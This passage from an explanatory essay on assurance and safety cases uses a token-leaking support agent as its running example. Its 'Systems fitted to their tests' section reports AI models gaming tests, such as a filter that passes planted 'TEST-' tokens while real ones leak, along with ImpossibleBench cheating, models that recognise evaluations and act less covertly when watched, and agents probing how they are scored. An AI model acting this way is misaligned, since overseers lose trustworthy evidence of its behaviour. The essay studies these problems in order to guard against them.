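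According to Hawkins and colleagues, a confidence argument has to convince a sceptical reader that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining uncertainties, and that these are too small to cause concern. To support the link between G1 and Sn1, the company could point out that its programmers normally use the word "token" for tokens and that the search has caught such lines before. It could also list uncertainties, including other variable names and the third-party code in the `vendor` folder.

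The company would get stuck trying to show that these uncertainties are small. Hawkins and colleagues recommend asking how likely the missing evidence, if produced, would be to contradict the claim. In their example, nobody has analysed whether some source code contains infinite loops, so the author has to consider how likely an analysis would be to find one. For G1, the missing evidence is an inspection of the logs. Programmers often rename variables, so the company could not dismiss the chance that an inspection would find a token. The author would discover that the link does not hold by trying to write the confidence argument, which is a good reason to write one even if few people read it.

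The separation is less clear than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues restrict the safety argument to claims about the system and allow test reports only as solutions or context. Read strictly, this rule excludes evidence assertions from the safety argument, because they are claims about the report. But in one of their examples, the goal is that stress testing "demonstrates" that a component can tolerate its operating forces, which combines a claim about the test with a claim about the component.

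### How well people find bad inferences

All these criteria depend on people applying them well. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and the treatment of safety cases as paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice. Review also requires manual work and expensive expertise, according to *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016). For security cases, which include the token example, Mohamad's literature review in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2021) found many methods for creating cases but a lack of quality assurance for the finished cases.

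Some direct evidence about reviewers comes from Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expertise in the field could follow. The first concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. The second concerned a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay in Switzerland, meant to stay safe for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of a single safety case for the whole of European airspace. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked reasoning they considered faulty and wrote down why. They then compared notes and agreed on a list.

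| Safety argument | Flagged by reviewer A | Flagged by reviewer B | Agreed fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation (nine pages of GSN) | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay (22 pages of text) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole European airspace (two pages of GSN) | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The two reviewers eventually agreed on 45 fallacies, but their independent readings had only eight of these in common. Part of this gap arose because they marked repeated instances differently. The vertical separation argument used one doubtful inference many times, and reviewer A marked only the first few instances while reviewer B marked them all. But even when the whole category containing this inference is excluded, the reviewers had only four of the remaining 29 fallacies in common. In the vertical separation argument, each also marked two instances of ambiguous language, with no overlap.

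The most common fault in the vertical separation case was evidence that did not support the claim directly above it. For example, four premises were meant to support the claim that there was "sufficient direct evidence" that the design of flight crew training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The other three established that parts of the training programme had been specified. In the whole-airspace study, both reviewers noticed that the argument went from the safety of each area to the safety of the whole but did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the controller of the next area.

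These results don't give a general error rate for reviewers. The study had only two reviewers, neither was assessing a case for approval, and Greenwell and colleagues set out to compile fallacies, not to measure agreement. Both aviation cases were preliminary. The study also didn't examine whether any of the systems was unsafe, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But it does give a reason not to accept a claim on one person's approval. Reviewer B found nothing wrong with the Opalinus Clay argument, while reviewer A found two places where it left out key evidence, and B later agreed.

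Greenwell and colleagues responded with a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, written for engineers with no training in logic. Several apply to the token case. An argument based on G1's single pass could treat the failure to find a leak as proof that there is none, which is an argument from ignorance. It also leaves out key evidence, since nobody has looked at a log.

### Language models as reviewers

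A language model can read a long case in minutes, without fatigue from repeated inferences. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could carry out the review method in the GSN standard. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published assurance cases, converted from diagrams into structured text. Each model applied each of the method's four steps to each case, five times with each of three prompt styles, for a total of 960 reviews. The models also rated the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed).

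The models' average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models agreed on individual ratings about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, ranged from about −0.16 to 0.15 across the steps and prompts. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings cluster around the same value, as they seem to here, but these results don't support treating a model's rating as a measurement of quality.

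The written comments were better, particularly when the prompt set out the review step by step. In a safety case for a pump that delivers pain medication, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no evidence beneath it. The same case used the label G3 for two different goals. Only one of them lacked support, but Gemini reported that both were unsupported. All the models missed some unsupported goals and some duplicate labels, which are structural faults that an ordinary program could find every time.

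One of the paper's authors scored every review for usefulness, again with 1 as the best score. The best average was 1.55 for structural checks and between 2.7 and 2.9 for the other three steps. Criticism of the argument, the step that includes the six attributes, scored 2.7. The models struggled most when they checked whether a case's author had explained each step well enough. They had no access to the documents that the cases cited and sometimes flagged those documents as problems, though a human reviewer without access would do little better.

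All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are far behind those now in use, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model could do today. Using newer models would not fix another limitation, which is that Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case. They could judge whether a comment was useful but could not calculate what share of the flaws a model had missed. Measuring that would require planting known flaws in otherwise sound cases and counting how many a model or a person finds.

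Models also write assurance cases, and these may have a new kind of weakness for reviewers to look for. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared 46 cases written by people with 217 generated by GPT-4o. They matched the elements of machine-written cases to those in human-written versions, then compared the links between elements. The matching recovered 99% of the human elements in one source of machine-written cases and 75% in the other, but the links agreed much less, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50 respectively, where 1 would mean identical links. If this pattern is general, a machine-written case could contain sensible claims and familiar evidence but connect them badly, and a reviewer who read only the text in the boxes would miss the bad connections.

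But the original machine-written cases had no recorded links. Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to add them for the study, so the low scores partly reflect that prompt. The makeup of the data also affects their other main result, that classifiers could distinguish human-written from machine-written cases. Most of the models they trained from scratch had F1 scores of about 0.96 to 0.98, but 61 of the 72 test cases were machine-written, so always answering "machine" would have scored an F1 of about 0.92. Also, 39 of the 46 human-written cases came from one drone project and used a different tree format, so a classifier may have learned to recognise the format. Ikhwantri and Marijan present the classifier as a way to flag cases for closer human inspection and do not claim that it measures the quality of an argument.

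### Challenge, independence and named faults

Defenders of expert judgement accept that reviewers are fallible and propose organising reviews to depend less on any one person's alertness. Hawkins argues that a better process would improve practice more than new notations or tools would. Under his method, authors look for ways the system may be unsafe. A reviewer given the same task has a reason to keep reading after finding the evidence that supports the claim.

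The GSN standard lets critics show such challenges in the diagram. A critic draws a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or an item of counter-evidence to whatever it disputes, and a cross marks any element or link that the challenge defeats. The guidance on review distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal supports the opposite conclusion. For example, a report of a failure rebuts the claim that the failure has never occurred. An undercutting challenge attacks the reasoning. For example, someone might conclude that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 miles an hour, but that reasoning fails if the car is on a private road.

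In the token case, a log file containing a customer's token would rebut G1. A variable called "credential" that can hold the token would undercut the step from Sn1 to G1, even if nobody had yet logged it. The critic should challenge that step rather than the search result, which is still valid. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that critics too easily attack sound evidence when the fault is in how the author has used it.

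Independence is meant to reduce bias, but it is a matter of degree. If the approving authority can't take part in an early review, the Club recommends people in the same organisation who have kept some distance from the case, or colleagues who can put themselves in the authority's place. It adds that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince, so a review by outsiders alone would lose their scrutiny. The 2006 study also gives a reason to have more than one reviewer, since either reader alone would have reported at most 18 of the 29 fallacies in the vertical separation case. A third reader might have found more, and the study can't show how many readers would be enough.

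The Club also asks reviewers to name the attribute that failed. "Lack of coverage" is more useful than "insufficient argument" because the author knows what to repair and other people can check the criticism. If a reviewer tells the company that its search lacks directness, the obvious response is to run the agent with known tokens and search the logs for them. Suppose the company does this for 50 conversations and finds nothing. A reviewer may then object that 50 conversations do not cover "never", and the company may reasonably ask how many would. The standard sets no threshold for coverage or any other attribute, so two competent reviewers could follow it correctly and still give very different answers.

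## Requiring a number: what passing tests show about failure rates

The company can work out how many conversations would be enough only if it replaces "never" with a maximum acceptable leak rate. Many reliability engineers accept test evidence only when it puts an upper limit on how often the system fails. At 95% confidence, the 50 clean conversations rule out a leak rate above about 6% of conversations. That limit is too high to justify putting a support agent into service.

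*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this standard was used in licensing Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's software-based protection system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. Reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim greater reliability for a simpler hardware system that backs up the software. Regulators accepted the new figure based on static analysis and evidence about the production process. Extensive testing on realistic demands supported it directly only after licensing.

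### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the company automates its log test, with one conversation and one planted token per run. Let p be the probability that the agent leaks the token in one conversation of the kind real customers have. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean series is very unlikely. The company can therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would produce such a series 5% of the time or less:

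(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to n = 3/p, so claiming half the failure rate takes about twice as many runs. The last column of the table assumes that each run takes 20 seconds and the company does one at a time.

| Claim about leaks | Clean runs needed at 95% | Clean runs needed at 99% | Time for the 95% series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 conversations | 299 | 459 | 1.7 hours |
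| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 17 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 7 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 1.9 years |

The 95% means that if the true leak rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, 2,995 runs would all be clean at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. To say that, an assessor also needs to judge how likely different rates were before the test.

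No number of passing runs can show that the agent never leaks. At 10,000 conversations a day, a leak rate just under 1 in 1,000 means nearly ten leaks a day, and a rate of 1 in a million means about one every hundred days. The company has to rewrite G1 to state a maximum leak rate, and someone has to decide that this rate is tolerable.

If one run leaks a token and the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, as Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, reproduce their figures for the claim that the software has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 test demands if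 none fails, 9,229 if one does and 13,855 if two do.

### Four side-claims behind the calculation

The arithmetic is simple, and the difficulty lies in the conditions it depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend writing such conditions into the case as claims with evidence of their own. They even add a side-claim that the listed conditions are the only ones that matter. The bound for the token test needs at least four:

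- The runs resemble real use. If the test conversations are all short and polite, they may never reach the code that handles timeouts and errors, where programmers tend to log everything they can.
- The runs are independent. If the company generates its 2,995 conversations from 30 templates, the result may be worth little more than 30 runs.
- The test detects every failure. Engineers call the part of a test that decides between pass and fail the oracle. An oracle that searches for the exact token will miss one that the software has split across two lines, encoded differently or sent to an outside logging service.
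- The system stays unchanged. A different prompt or an update to the language model counts as a change, just as new code does, and even a bug fix can add a worse bug.

Whether test outcomes are independent can determine what a series of passes shows about the failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled tests in which each outcome can influence the next. In the extreme case, every run repeats the outcome of the first. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands then passes a series of any length with probability 0.9999, so a million passes are no stronger evidence of a low failure rate than one.

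Salako and Zhao also considered a milder case, an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successes cluster together. As clean runs accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. It fell because tests that are too easy, or an oracle that misses failures, would also produce an extremely long clean series, and the assessor had never ruled those out. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), such doubts can make testing futile when the other evidence of reliability is weak.

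Test records can also leave out necessary detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log that records only "failure" does not distinguish the two. They found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to be cautious. A filter that removes tokens from the agent's logs would raise the same problem, since four recorded errors could mean four harmless lines deleted or four tokens let through.

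### Requirements that testing cannot reach

For some systems, testing cannot reach the required number of runs even if all four side-claims hold. The best-known requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure.

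They then asked what failure-free testing can contribute. They calculated that if an observer with no prior knowledge has watched a system run for T hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). This is one half when t equals T, so an even chance of a billion more hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 100,000 years. Prior knowledge helps only if it is already strong. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, must already believe before testing that the system will run for close to a million hours without failing.

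Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in a different way that same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. But the testing time depends heavily on how often the system receives an input. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

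The support agent is closer to the second kind of system. The company could finish its 3 million runs in a week by running 100 copies in parallel.

Both papers also examined the obvious ways around the problem, including testing and fixing faults until the software is good enough. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In the test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units, while total testing time rose from about 6,400 to about 74,000.

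Another way is redundancy. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails on one execution in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the system fails on about 3 executions in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show this independence without the testing that redundancy was meant to avoid. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The company would make the same mistake of assuming independence if it tested the agent and a log filter separately, found that each fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and multiplied the two rates to claim 1 in a million.

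Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although later writers often credit them with one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They wrote that what is feasible depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle mattered more than before. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the safety of software at the standard's most demanding level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

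### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about the design, the team and how similar products have behaved, and Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with test results. The usual methods require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, but experts find it hard to specify even one or two points on it. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or a few such judgements and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

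One of Bishop and colleagues' examples fits the agent. Before any test, an expert is 99% confident that the agent leaks a token in fewer than 1 in 2,000 conversations, a rate of 0.0005. The most pessimistic beliefs that agree with this statement put a 99% chance on a rate of exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance on an agent that leaks every time. The probability of a leak in the next conversation is then:

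0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

This is more than 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1% of doubt. The company now completes 50 clean runs, which rules out an agent that leaks every time. The worst remaining assumption for the 1% of doubt is a leak rate of about 1 in 50, because a much higher rate would probably have produced a leak during the runs and a much lower one would add little risk. Under that assumption, Bayes' theorem gives a reduction in the doubt from 1% to about 0.4%. The worst-case probability of a leak in the next conversation falls to 0.000573, or about 1 in 1,750.

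The same 50 runs by themselves ruled out only leak rates above about 6%. The new figure therefore depends almost entirely on the expert's initial 99%, and a search of the source code for the word "token" would be a poor basis for that. Further clean runs cannot bring the figure below 0.0005, because the expert gave no grounds for believing in a lower rate.

This floor disappears if the expert also gives some probability that the software contains no relevant fault. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a safety system used across a fleet of cars. If there was an even chance at the start that its software was free of such faults, and the fleet has run for a year without a failure, the chance of a second year without one is above 80% even under the worst assumptions. This reasoning suits G1 because the ordinary program code around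 the model may contain no path for a token to reach a log. The company would still need evidence for the initial probability, and Strigini and Povyakalo accept that nobody can be certain even that past products were free of faults.

Conservatism also increases the amount of testing needed. For the claim about the next 46 demands, Salako and Muhammad (2025) found that an assessor who specified only part of the prior needed 46,861 failure-free demands instead of 4,602. In some cases, no number of successes after a single failure would be enough.

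### Systems fitted to their tests

All these calculations assume that the leak rate is the same in the test as in use. That assumption breaks down when people, or a training process, adjust the system until it passes. Even repeating the test can be enough to produce a misleading pass. An agent that leaks in 1 conversation in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a series of 2,995 runs. Suppose the team responds to each failed series with a small change that doesn't affect the leak, then runs a new series. The team has a 64% chance of at least one pass within 20 series, and may report only that pass in the safety case.

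A coding model with access to the test could find a way to pass it in one attempt without stopping the leak. If every planted token begins with "TEST-", a filter that deletes any string with that prefix will pass every run while real tokens still reach the logs, and another million runs would not reveal the problem.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this tendency in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. A correct solution would therefore fail, and any pass meant that the model had satisfied the tests by violating its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. This shows that a pass can come from the wrong behaviour, but it does not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, because real tests seldom contradict a specification so directly.

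Wrong code can pass weak tests without any cheating. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined fixes proposed by three automated tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that counts an issue as solved when selected tests pass. They found that 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own test suite.

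In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates the score because the runs no longer resemble new work. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, and this faulty oracle lowers the score. Nobody can assume that the two errors cancel out.

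Language models raise a further difficulty because they can sometimes recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human baseline was 0.92. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated. A series of passed tests from such a model may therefore be little evidence of how it behaves in real use.

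METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had apparently been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### Hidden tests, independent tests and planted faults

The simplest remedy is to keep the tests where neither programmers nor coding models can read them. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate almost to zero. Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn something from every result. For the final series, the company should use new conversations based on real ones, with tokens in the real format, and record every attempt, including failures.

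It also helps if the person who writes the test works from the wording of G1 and has not seen the code. A model that writes both the code and the test can make the same mistake twice, for example by forgetting that error reports go to a separate log. Having separate authors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions written by separate teams fail together because some inputs are harder than others, and people working independently tend to go wrong on the same ones. Testers presumably overlook some of the same cases as programmers.

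Mutation testing measures how well a test catches faults. Engineers make many copies of a program, plant a different fault in each, and count how many copies the test rejects. The company could build 40 faulty versions of its agent. One might log the token under the name "credential", another encode it first, and another leak it through third-party code in the `vendor` folder. If the test catches 36 of the 40, its detection rate is roughly 90%. To support the 1 in 1,000 claim, the company needs 2,995 clean runs if the test is certain to catch every leak, 3,328 if it has a 90% chance of catching each one, and 5,990 if it has a 50% chance.

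That correction assumes the test misses leaks at random. If the agent's only leak follows one of the four routes the test never detects, no number of runs will reveal it. The four misses are therefore more useful than the percentage, since each points to a specific repair.

Traditional mutation testing produces large numbers of faults, many of them irrelevant to the claim. Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used language models to plant faults related to privacy and then to write tests that caught them. They ran the system on 10,795 classes (units of program code) and obtained 571 new tests. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the proposed tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, so people still had to decide which tests were relevant to the claim.

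### A number for the whole argument

A failure rate applies to one claim, but a safety case may contain dozens, and some people want a number for the top claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which a frontier model's risk is unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more. No series of trials can measure a probability that low. In the sketch, Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue instead that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such an event, and they do not claim that this argument would be sufficient. Any figure for the top claim would have to come from people's confidence in the claims beneath it.

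Combining those judgements is difficult because the result depends mainly on how the doubts are related, which is usually what reviewers know least about. Suppose a top claim needs 20 lower claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. The chance that all 20 are true is about 36% if the claims are independent, 95% if they are either all true or all false, and zero in the worst case.

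Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to produce such numbers for an argument that a model cannot cause harm through cyber misuse. They found it hard to quantify confidence, but also found that trying to do so can improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models carry out a Delphi exercise, in which panel members normally give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. This can make it easier to see where a number came from, but it doesn't make the number right, and copies of one model are not independent experts.

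Graydon and Holloway (2017) had already questioned the whole approach in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. They examined twelve published techniques. The proponents had mostly offered a worked example with a plausible answer, and had not tested their techniques against real outcomes. Graydon and Holloway varied the examples and showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

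The two papers disagree less than their aims suggest. Barrett and colleagues value the work of estimating at least as much as the figure it produces, and nothing in Graydon and Holloway's criticism contradicts this. The figure becomes dangerous when an executive who took no part in the estimating compares "92% confident" with a threshold. Nobody has checked such figures against enough finished systems to know whether cases rated at 92% turn out to be right 92% of the time.

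Littlewood and Strigini still defend probability as the natural way to express uncertainty. In their 2011 article, they note that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. They reply that these critics also believe some practices give better assurance than others, which is itself a claim about how often systems fail. They also count an argument as successful when it ends with low confidence in a flight control system.

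That is a good reason to count failures where trials can be repeated, as they can for the token test, but a weaker reason to attach a percentage to a reviewer's belief that a list of hazards is complete, because that percentage is not based on trials. Bloomfield and Rushby also want more rigour, but they mostly advise against numerical values, even for single items of evidence, and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. A percentage can also hide the reason for a doubt, for example that nobody has looked at the error logs.

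## Requiring that no reasonable doubt remains

An unread error log is a specific reason to doubt G1, and the company can act on it by reading the log. Robin Bloomfield, of the British firm Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, built their method, Assurance 2.0, around such specific doubts. They accept a case only if it is indefeasible, meaning that people have considered and countered every reasonable doubt so thoroughly that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*).

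The standard does not require certainty. The company will never rule out every conceivable way a token could reach a log, and it may knowingly accept a small doubt if it records that decision. But it must not ignore a doubt that someone has raised, or stop looking while there could be credible doubts it hasn't found. People have to judge which doubts are credible and when the search has gone far enough, so Assurance 2.0 needs competent reviewers as much as the York method does. But it gives them a more specific question to answer: what could they learn tomorrow that would make them withdraw the agent?

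### Arguments without gaps

*CoDefeater* (2024), a study of whether language models can find flaws in assurance cases, describes inductive arguments as typical. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps between claims to be deductive instead, so that the parent claim must be true if everything beneath it is true.

The author of the industrial press case simply assumed that all credible hazards are known, so every sub-claim could be true and the press could still injure somebody in a way that nobody had listed. In Assurance 2.0, the author would turn the assumption into a side-claim and support it, for example with evidence that a competent team applied an accepted method of hazard analysis and also considered hazards in combination. The step then has this form:

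side-claim AND sub-claim 1 AND … AND sub-claim n ⇒ parent claim

Logically, the side-claim is one more sub-claim. Authors draw it separately because it concerns whether the others are enough.

Assurance 2.0 permits only five kinds of step, so authors have fewer choices to make and reviewers know which side-claims to look for. The table shows each kind applied to the support agent.

| Step | What it does | Example | Side-claim to support |
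|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The agent protects credentials" becomes G1 | G1 captures what customers need |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list | One claim each for the activity log, the error log and the outside logging service | The agent writes no other logs |
| Substitution | Moves from one property or description of the system to another | A result about source code supports a claim about the running program | The company built the program from that code |
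| Calculation | Computes one value from others | Leaks per day from leaks per conversation | The traffic figure is right |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about it | The job's output supports a claim about what the search found | The output is genuine |

Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument sound when its steps fit together, evaluators accept the justification for each one, the evidence carries enough weight and any remaining doubts are negligible. The premises and conclusion of such an argument are plausible rather than certain.

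### Measured and useful claims

Logic cannot show whether a test report is good enough to establish a claim, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing two claims at the bottom of the tree. The author records what the evidence is in a measured claim and what it means for the system in a useful claim. A theory explains why the measured claim leads to the useful one. Experts develop and review this theory outside the case, and side-claims give the conditions under which it applies.

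Their standard example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program. Tests achieve it when they make every decision in the code go both ways and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The measured claim is that the team tested the software against its requirements and achieved MC/DC. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. Roughly, if tests written only from the requirements exercise all of the code, then some requirement leads to each part of it.

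A programmer could ruin this reasoning by adding tests just to reach lines that no other test had run. The coverage figure would be just as high but would no longer support the useful claim. *CLARISSA* (2023), by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes software tools for Assurance 2.0. In its version of the theory, whoever writes the safety case must therefore first show that the tests are based on the requirements and cover them completely.

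Writing both claims can also reveal that one of them is wrong. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its aircraft. Inspectors had counted bullet holes in damaged planes that returned:

| Part of the plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of the plane | 1.8 |

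Of the three named parts, the fuselage had the most holes. The natural measured claim is about damage, and it doesn't support the useful claim that armour there would save the most planes, because all the evidence came from planes that had survived. The measured claim should instead be that the fuselage is the part that can take the heaviest damage without the plane being lost. Planes with heavy engine damage had presumably not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where there were no bullet holes.

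For the access-token job, the evidence assertion from the reviewer's version of the case is already a measured claim: the search found no logging call containing the word "token" in the files it read. A useful claim could be that no logging call in `src` writes an access token. The theory connecting them would be about how programmers name things, and it would need at least three side-claims:

- Every variable that can hold an access token has "token" in its name.
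- No logging call writes a larger object, such as a complete web request, with the token inside it.
- The search recognises every kind of statement that writes to a log.

The company has no evidence for any of these, and a variable called "credential" would make the first one false. Even with all three, the argument would need another step to reach G1, because the useful claim does not cover the code in `vendor`.

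### Weighing a result against the opposite claim

A reviewer might accept a useful claim mainly because they believed it before seeing any evidence. To separate the contribution of the evidence from the earlier belief, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which philosophers developed to describe how strongly evidence supports a claim. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. For evidence E and claim C, Good's measure is:

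log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

The fraction divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the measure is zero and the evidence does not help decide whether the claim is true. A negative value counts against the claim.

The probabilities in the next table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a search would pass most leaking agents, because most leaks would take a form it cannot detect, and that a test with planted tokens has enough realistic runs to catch nearly all leaking agents. The logarithms are base 10.

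| Evidence | Chance of a pass if G1 is true | Chance of a pass if G1 is false | Good's measure | Belief in G1, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search passes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 61% |
| Planted-token test passes | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.30 | 95% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds on the claim by the fraction inside the logarithm. The search changes even odds (1 to 1) to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58 to 1, which is a probability of 61%. The planted-token test changes even odds to 19.8 to 1.

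A manager who was already 95% sure of G1 would be about 97% sure after the search alone. That is higher than the 95% an undecided colleague would reach after the much better test, but nearly all of the manager's confidence comes from their starting belief.

Evidence that fits a claim can count against it. I. J. Good imagined that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no white ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so someone who began with even odds should now be about 9% confident that all ravens are black.

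Bloomfield and Rushby mainly want assessors to ask whether the result would have been the same if the claim were false. They apply this question to the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored, so the claim should be that it passed N in succession with no other failures.

The same reasoning explains why adding a different kind of evidence supports a claim more than repetition does. A second item of evidence helps most when, given the first, it would be unlikely unless the claim were true. Running the search again on the same commit adds nothing, since it would pass again whether or not G1 is true. Suppose the company adds a second search with a slightly longer word list, which, once the first has passed, would pass 99% of sound agents and 95% of leaking ones. Belief in G1 rises only from 61% to 62%. If the company runs the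 planted-token test instead, and the probabilities in the table still hold after a passed search, belief rises to 97%.

### Raising and answering doubts

People who build a safety case tend to notice whatever supports it. Under Assurance 2.0, they should therefore look for defeaters throughout development and record them. A defeater may begin as a vague suspicion that something is wrong with a step in the case. The investigator then turns it into a specific counter-claim and supports it with an argument and, if necessary, evidence.

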